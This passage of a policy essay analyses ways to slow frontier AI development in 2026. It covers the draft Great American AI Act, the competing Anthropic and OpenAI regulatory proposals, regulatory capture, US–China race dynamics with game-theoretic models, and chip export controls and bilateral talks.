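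The pact also weakens as the race nears its end, because less time is left to punish anyone who breaks it. A developer that believes its next model will decide the race has little reason to fear retaliation from its rivals, but a fine or a blocked release can still deter it.

A statute is stronger than an industry pact on almost every point, but it takes longer to put in place. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI policy to the scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to hurry Treebeard, a sentient tree who takes a whole day to say hello. A pact could help in the meantime, but it could also reduce the pressure for a law if legislators decide that the industry has solved the problem.

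### The Great American AI Act

The most developed federal bill in the summer of 2026 was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposes passing it unchanged.

The bill would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, $100 million a year and the power to make rules. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors licensed by the Center. Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so Bullock expects the auditors to compete by being undemanding, but a federal regulator could revoke the licence of an auditor that approved everything.

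Under the bill, the Center could penalise a developer that didn't hire an auditor or refused to hand over records, but Bullock finds no clear penalty for a developer that cooperates and then ignores the auditor's advice. If an auditor recommended a two-month delay to repair a safeguard, the developer might be able to release the model anyway. Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to close this gap.

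In exchange, the bill would override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The bill defines development to include training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. It would therefore probably override a state law that imposed a waiting period before training or release, even though it contains no such period itself. Someone who wants to slow frontier development could reasonably prefer to keep the present state laws, since states could still pass stricter ones.

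Bullock favors a revised version, arguing that the federal government needs time to build expertise. If AI becomes dangerous enough in two years to need strict rules, an agency that already employs evaluators and inspects companies could enforce them much sooner than a new one. The bill could make a later slowdown more credible even if it didn't delay any models at first.

In July 2026 the bill was still a discussion draft, and neither sponsor appeared to have the backing of their party's leaders. By early December Congress had passed no law in response to Amodei's proposals, according to VandeHei and Allen. A Democratic majority could pass a stricter bill in 2027 but would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to make it law.

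### The power to block a model

In June 2026 Anthropic published a proposal that went further than the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Quartz reports that Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or delay deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if their developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

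OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier, which also included compulsory testing before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the government's evaluator could not block a model. If the evaluator missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting. Suppose the evaluator has enough staff to test four models by the deadline and developers submit six. Two models would reach the market without a completed test. If the rule required approval, developers would have to wait for the results on all six, so a staff shortage would slow them down.

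Requiring approval could delay safe models for months if the regulator is understaffed. It also gives officials a great deal of power over individual companies, though a statute could require officials to publish their criteria and allow companies to appeal.

Testing may achieve very little without the power to block a model. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi notes that major developers already test their models and bring in outside testers. He also doubts that written risk assessments will restrain a company that wants to evade them. Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps another as its actual policy.

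The two companies also disagreed about state laws. OpenAI wanted a federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before the government had working tests, developers would face neither set of rules for a time. Anthropic wanted to keep state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strict. In November Amodei went further, arguing that states should usually be free to exceed federal rules and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. But a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and UA.News reports that an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it, including its treatment of state laws.

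### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that safety rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models. Many businesses use small custom models, and testing each one would cost proportionally far more.

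The arithmetic supports him. If audits, evaluators and legal work cost $50 million a year, that is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. The larger company might gain from a rule requiring this spending even if the rule made nobody safer.

Exempting companies below a minimum size addresses much of this. A company with $100 million in revenue and a small research budget would be exempt from Anthropic's June proposal. But the threshold creates what Khan calls a "tollbooth" for start-ups that want to enter the frontier. Under the same assumptions, a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue would pay 10% of that revenue. The government could lower this barrier by paying for the tests itself or by charging in proportion to revenue.

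A threshold also leaves out smaller models, which VandeHei and Allen note pose risks too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. A rule that covers more of the danger will therefore tend to place more of a burden on small firms.

Capture can also happen after a law passes. Legislators may choose a sensible goal in public but leave the technical standards to an agency that depends on developers for expertise. Khan sees this danger in OpenAI's proposal that the government develop its tests together with the companies. Public consultation would help, as would giving the agency enough money to hire its own experts.

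The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, doubts that this is a typical case of capture. He argues that capture usually develops slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are largely wary of the industry. Albergotti judged in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their warnings. A sincere company can still propose rules that favour it, so the better test is whether a rule would reduce danger enough to justify its effect on competition.

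### Frozen market shares

Smaller developers fear that a slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, a gap that would remain if everyone stopped. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, makes the same objection to a private agreement among the companies that already have the most computing power and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warns that rivals shut out in this way must sell themselves to a leader or close.

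This argument is strong against freezing all development but weaker against limits that apply only at the frontier. Suppose the leaders release two generations a year, and a legally required wait delays each by 22.5 days, as in the earlier example. Over a year, a follower exempt from the wait would narrow a six-month gap to about four and a half months. The rule would then help competition among developers, although the leaders would still have more customers and computing power.

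The follower would eventually reach the frontier and have to wait too. A fixed limit on capability would also let it catch up, but would prevent it from ever overtaking the leaders by building a better model. The follower would have to compete on price, reliability or service, where large companies often have an advantage. A limit that rises as safety improves would reduce this problem, provided every developer could qualify on the same terms.

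### Who controls the calendar

Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. OpenAI's second pause and Anthropic's training delay partly meet his challenge, though neither company stopped selling its products, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay.

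Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't verify the training delay, and says the same of the 14-day wait because Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. A company could call a project safety research and continue almost as before.

Anthropic's defenders can cite a bigger sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. But this is also the company's own account, and outsiders can't check what it would have released in February.

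Evaluators inside the company could check the original schedule and see what researchers were doing during a pause. Zvi reports that developers have let evaluators in but given them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could address part of this problem by requiring developers to file their planned training and release dates confidentially with a regulator, and to report and explain every change. Developers could still file dates they never meant to keep, but the regulator could compare those dates with orders for computing time, staffing plans and statements to investors.

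## Governments that are themselves racing

A government that fears a foreign rival has more to lose by slowing its own developers. In the earlier example, a government that would lose 4 by backing down had a 50% chance of imposing its fine of 10, because developers thought enforcement would cost it between 0 and 8. Suppose a rival state gains from every delay, which adds 2 to the cost of enforcement. The range is now 2 to 10, so the chance of a fine falls to 25% and the expected penalty to 2.5. Each developer then holds back only if it is more than 75% sure its competitor will.

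The same fear makes promises of help more believable, because the government gains from keeping them. With a subsidy for speed worth only 1, the expected penalty of 2.5 would then be too low to slow any developer.

President Trump also gave America's lead over China as his reason for cancelling the order with a 90-day review in May 2026. Rivalry weakens some threats, but it makes a threat to keep a model from foreign users more believable, because carrying it out also denies the model to the rival.

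### "If we slow down, China wins"

The usual argument against slowing American developers has four premises:

1. Chinese developers are close behind.
2. They would not slow down if American developers did.
3. Even a short lead in AI decides a great deal.
4. Restraint at home uses up that lead.

Chinese developers do seem to be close. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Amodei estimated more recently that American developers seldom lead by more than six to 12 months. Chris McGuire, a former US security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump, however, claims that the United States leads "by a lot" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). If he is right, the argument is weaker,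 because a country that is far ahead can pause for a while without losing its lead.

There is much less evidence on whether China would slow down too. The Chinese government wants to narrow the gap with the United States, and Chinese cities subsidise computing. But regulators have required companies to register public chatbots since 2023, so the government is willing to hold back some products. Trump has ruled out a slowdown, so Chinese leaders have had no American offer to respond to.

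Trump summed up the value of a lead when he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (his administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises this view, traces it to the theory that a much stronger country deters attacks without having to fight. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes the more practical argument that American developers must stay ahead because their models are the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

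A lead of a few months is decisive only if the leader can use those months to do something the follower can't later undo. If capability doubles every year in both countries, a country with a six-month lead is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival, but the rival reaches each level of capability six months later. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, and the Soviet Union still built its own bomb. AI could be different if the leader's models speed up the leader's research so much that the gap in months keeps growing.

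Some kinds of restraint use up the lead faster than others. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait before using a new model for research delayed each generation by 22.5 or 67.5 days, depending on how useful the old model still was. With two generations a year and no change in China's pace, a seven-month lead would last almost five years with the shorter delay and about 19 months with the longer one.

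China's pace might change, however, because its developers learn from American models. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. If half of China's progress came from copying, a three-month American pause would shrink the lead by only about a month and a half. Some restraint could even preserve the lead, which would disappear if someone stole a frontier model's weights. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed a training run to prevent such theft.

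The argument for racing is strongest if AI will soon do most AI research, since a country that waited too long might never catch up. The best reply is that China's leaders can make the same argument. If both governments accept it, both race, and an accident by either could endanger both. In Abraham and colleagues' model, mutual restraint is possible only if this shared danger outweighs what a country gains by accelerating alone. The chance of restraint therefore depends heavily on how dangerous leaders think AI is. Trump called it "almost completely good" in November, with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

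### When catching up makes a race safer

The China argument assumes that the United States is safer when China is further behind. In a preliminary draft of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that this is true only under some conditions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes their model as a mixture of a nuclear arms race and a race for a patent.

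Two states compete to deploy a powerful technology. Each has one of three levels of knowledge about it and can see the other's level. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version its knowledge allows. More powerful versions improve its chance of winning but raise the risk of a disaster. A state that waits may learn more, and at the highest level of knowledge it can win without any risk of disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, their enmity, is between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

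A simplified calculation shows when a state that is behind will gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *p*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses anyway. Deploying is better when

*e* > *d*/(*d* + *p*).

If the chance of disaster is 20% and the chance of winning is 30%, the state gambles when enmity is above 0.4. If weak technology lowers its chance of winning to 5%, it gambles only when enmity is above 0.8.

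Catching up can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. A capable and hostile follower deploys a risky version while it is behind, but once it draws level it has a fair chance of winning without cutting corners, so it can wait. If enmity is moderate, or the follower is very weak, the follower doesn't deploy a risky version while it is behind. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous, because it gives the follower a reason to deploy one.

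Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys the most powerful version it can if doing so carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If researchers lower this chance to just under 17%, both states deploy at full power throughout the race, and the total risk rises. Large enough improvements in safety bring the total risk down again.

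Nobody has measured the enmity between the United States and China on this scale, so officials can't use the model to decide whether to widen the gap. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker and, where several outcomes are possible, assumes the safest one. In the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants responded to their rival's last move as well as to being behind, so one reckless choice could provoke another.

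### Knowing how good the rival is

A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one, and Allied investigators learned only in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2024) models how knowledge of capabilities changes the danger of a race. It compares states that know nobody's capability, states that know only their own, and states that know everyone's.

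When states learn how capable their rivals are, those that discover a large gap compete less, because the follower has little hope of winning and the leader has little fear of losing. But states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, the race is less dangerous when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive.

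A race is more decisive when a small advantage in performance adds more to the chance of winning. For example, a state that performs 10% better than its rival might win 52% of the time in one race and 72% in a more decisive one. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, but their model is of the most decisive kind of race, in which the team with the highest score always wins. Officials who believe that "whoever wins SI wins" should therefore worry more about publishing a narrow gap than officials who think coming second would be tolerable.

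### Sharing discoveries so that a rival drops out

A leader could also reward its rival for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not making weapons. No outside court enforces the deal. The leader stops sharing if the follower rejoins the race, and the follower can rejoin if the leader stops sharing.

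When the rewards of leading are high, sharing discoveries to keep a follower out of the race works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. Suppose winning is worth 100 and racing costs the follower 10. A follower with a 20% chance of winning expects to gain 10 from the race, so discoveries worth slightly more than that would keep it out. A follower with a 45% chance expects to gain 35, so the leader might have to share the discoveries that keep it ahead. If the follower has almost no chance, the leader has little reason to share anything.

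Trump has made it clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead in AI with China, and the United States restricts which chips China can buy.

### Chip controls as a way to afford caution

Export controls can give a country more time for caution by slowing its rival. Suppose the United States leads China by seven months and wants to keep a lead of at least four, so it can delay by three months in total. If a chip shortage limits China to 20 months' worth of progress in the next two years, the lead grows to 11 months, and the United States can delay by seven. But the controls don't oblige American developers to use the extra four months on safety rather than on extending their lead.

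The main objection to controls is that they give China a reason to improve its own chip industry. If China then makes 14 months' worth of progress a year instead of 12, the four months are gone after two more years. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, made similar arguments for years, and called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in an interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia earned money from selling chips to China, which is a reason to treat his argument with care but doesn't refute it.

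Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. When some Nvidia chips reached China in August 2026, Chinese-made ones already dominated the market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). But by then Beijing was limiting imports to protect its own industry. If it would have done this anyway, export controls harmed the United States less than Huang feared. But if Beijing decided it needed its own chips because of earlier controls, relaxing them came too late to change its mind. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are still "probably many years behind".

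The newest controls also cover chips that Chinese companies rent. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for foreign data centres, such as those in South-East Asia where Chinese developers have trained models. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a Chinese company more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips provide, which is far less than a frontier training run needs. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre starts using them for such a customer. This closes a gap that would have let Chinese developers avoid the controls by moving their work abroad, at least while they depend on American chips.

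### The reversals on Nvidia's H20 and H200

A policy of preserving a lead for years works best if companies and foreign governments expect it to last. The US government has changed its policy on exports of Nvidia's chips to China several times. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

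In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25% of sales. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* reports that the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips and that Democrats in Congress called the change a huge mistake. In January the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences and began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that the conditions included independent tests in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the number Nvidia shipped to American customers.

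China's position changed too. In January its officials reportedly allowed purchases only in special cases, such as university research. In March they approved imports, and Nvidia restarted production that it had stopped because it couldn't sell to China, according to PC Gamer's *China approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*. The United States later cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the companies held off buying on Beijing's guidance. Beijing was reacting to unspecified changes on the American side, and it reportedly feared that the chips had hidden vulnerabilities, since they had to pass through the United States so that the US government could collect its share.

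A US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China by mid-July (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Deliveries then grew, and in the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of H200s and other licensed chips from the same family. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips. Financial Express reports that Nvidia gave no reason and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

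Washington had not withdrawn its permission. Bessent said three days later that China could still buy the H200 with a licence. But different parts of the government seemed to want different things. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said a senior Commerce official had pressed staff to approve sales faster. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the stricter rule on foreign data centres, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

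A buyer in China has to allow for another reversal. Suppose a developer that builds its systems around Nvidia chips will save 30 if supplies continue but lose 50 if they stop. It should choose Nvidia only if the chance of a cut-off is below 37.5%. After so many changes in less than two years, a Chinese developer could easily put the chance higher. An unreliable promise of chips therefore encourages Chinese developers to switch to domestic suppliers, as a ban would, while the chips that do arrive still help China catch up. If a ban is unreliable, American developers can't count on the extra lead when they decide whether to delay a model.

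### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments began talking about AI risks in 2026 while continuing to compete. In May, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI. Officials held the first session during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next day, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

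The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding extends one from 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The new agreement doesn't limit how fast anyone trains or releases a model, and Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition".

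In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he afterwards told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". An American developer could reasonably conclude that some joint safety standards are possible and that a compulsory slowdown is unlikely while he is president.

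China has responded to calls for a slowdown by asking for cooperation on safety, without offering to train models more slowly. Xi told Trump that their countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. This commits China to little, since almost any pace of development is compatible with it, but the statement makes it harder for American officials to claim that China refuses to discuss the danger.

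Britain has also called for a global pact on AI, an idea that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed. Britain can host talks and help test models, but it can't slow the leading American and Chinese developers by itself. Its proposal would affect their pace only if both their governments joined.

### Checking and enforcing a mutual slowdown

Even the incident channel needs institutions that the two countries have not yet built. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two must then agree on which incidents to report to each other and employ technical staff to do the reporting. They must also protect sensitive information, since a report about an escaped model could reveal what the model can do.

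A mutual slowdown would need much more. Each side would have to know:

- how many advanced chips the other has, and where they are;
- whether those chips are training a new model or only running existing ones;
- how capable the other side's unreleased models are;
- whether developers are using those models to build better ones.

The chips are the easiest part to check, because large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But if a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 98% of them, the missing 20,000 could be enough for a large training run. Checking what the chips are used for would require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the data centres, and each government would suspect the other of using them to steal secrets.

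Chip policy also affects these checks. The November rule makes foreign data centres identify their Chinese customers, which gives American officials a partial record of the computing power that China rents abroad. But as developers in China switch to Chinese chips, officials can learn less from American sales records about how much computing power those developers have at home. Controls that slow China now may therefore make a later agreement harder to verify.

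Enforcement is also harder between states than between a government and a company. A developer can sometimes sue a government that breaks a promise, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's ban, and a government can fine a developer that breaks the law or block its products. No court can compel the United States or China to keep an agreement on AI. If China cheated, the United States could resume racing, which would bring back the danger it wanted to avoid, or impose tariffs, which would also hurt American buyers. An American president can abandon an informal agreement at will, and a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate.

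Tying AI to trade could help deter cheating on a slowdown. The September summit also produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. If one side valued cheating at 10 and the other had a 50% chance of detecting it, the threat to withdraw trade benefits worth more than 20 to the cheater would deter it. But a quarrel over tariffs could also end the cooperation on AI. In September the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months, to January 2027, which is shorter than many of the delays a slowdown would involve.
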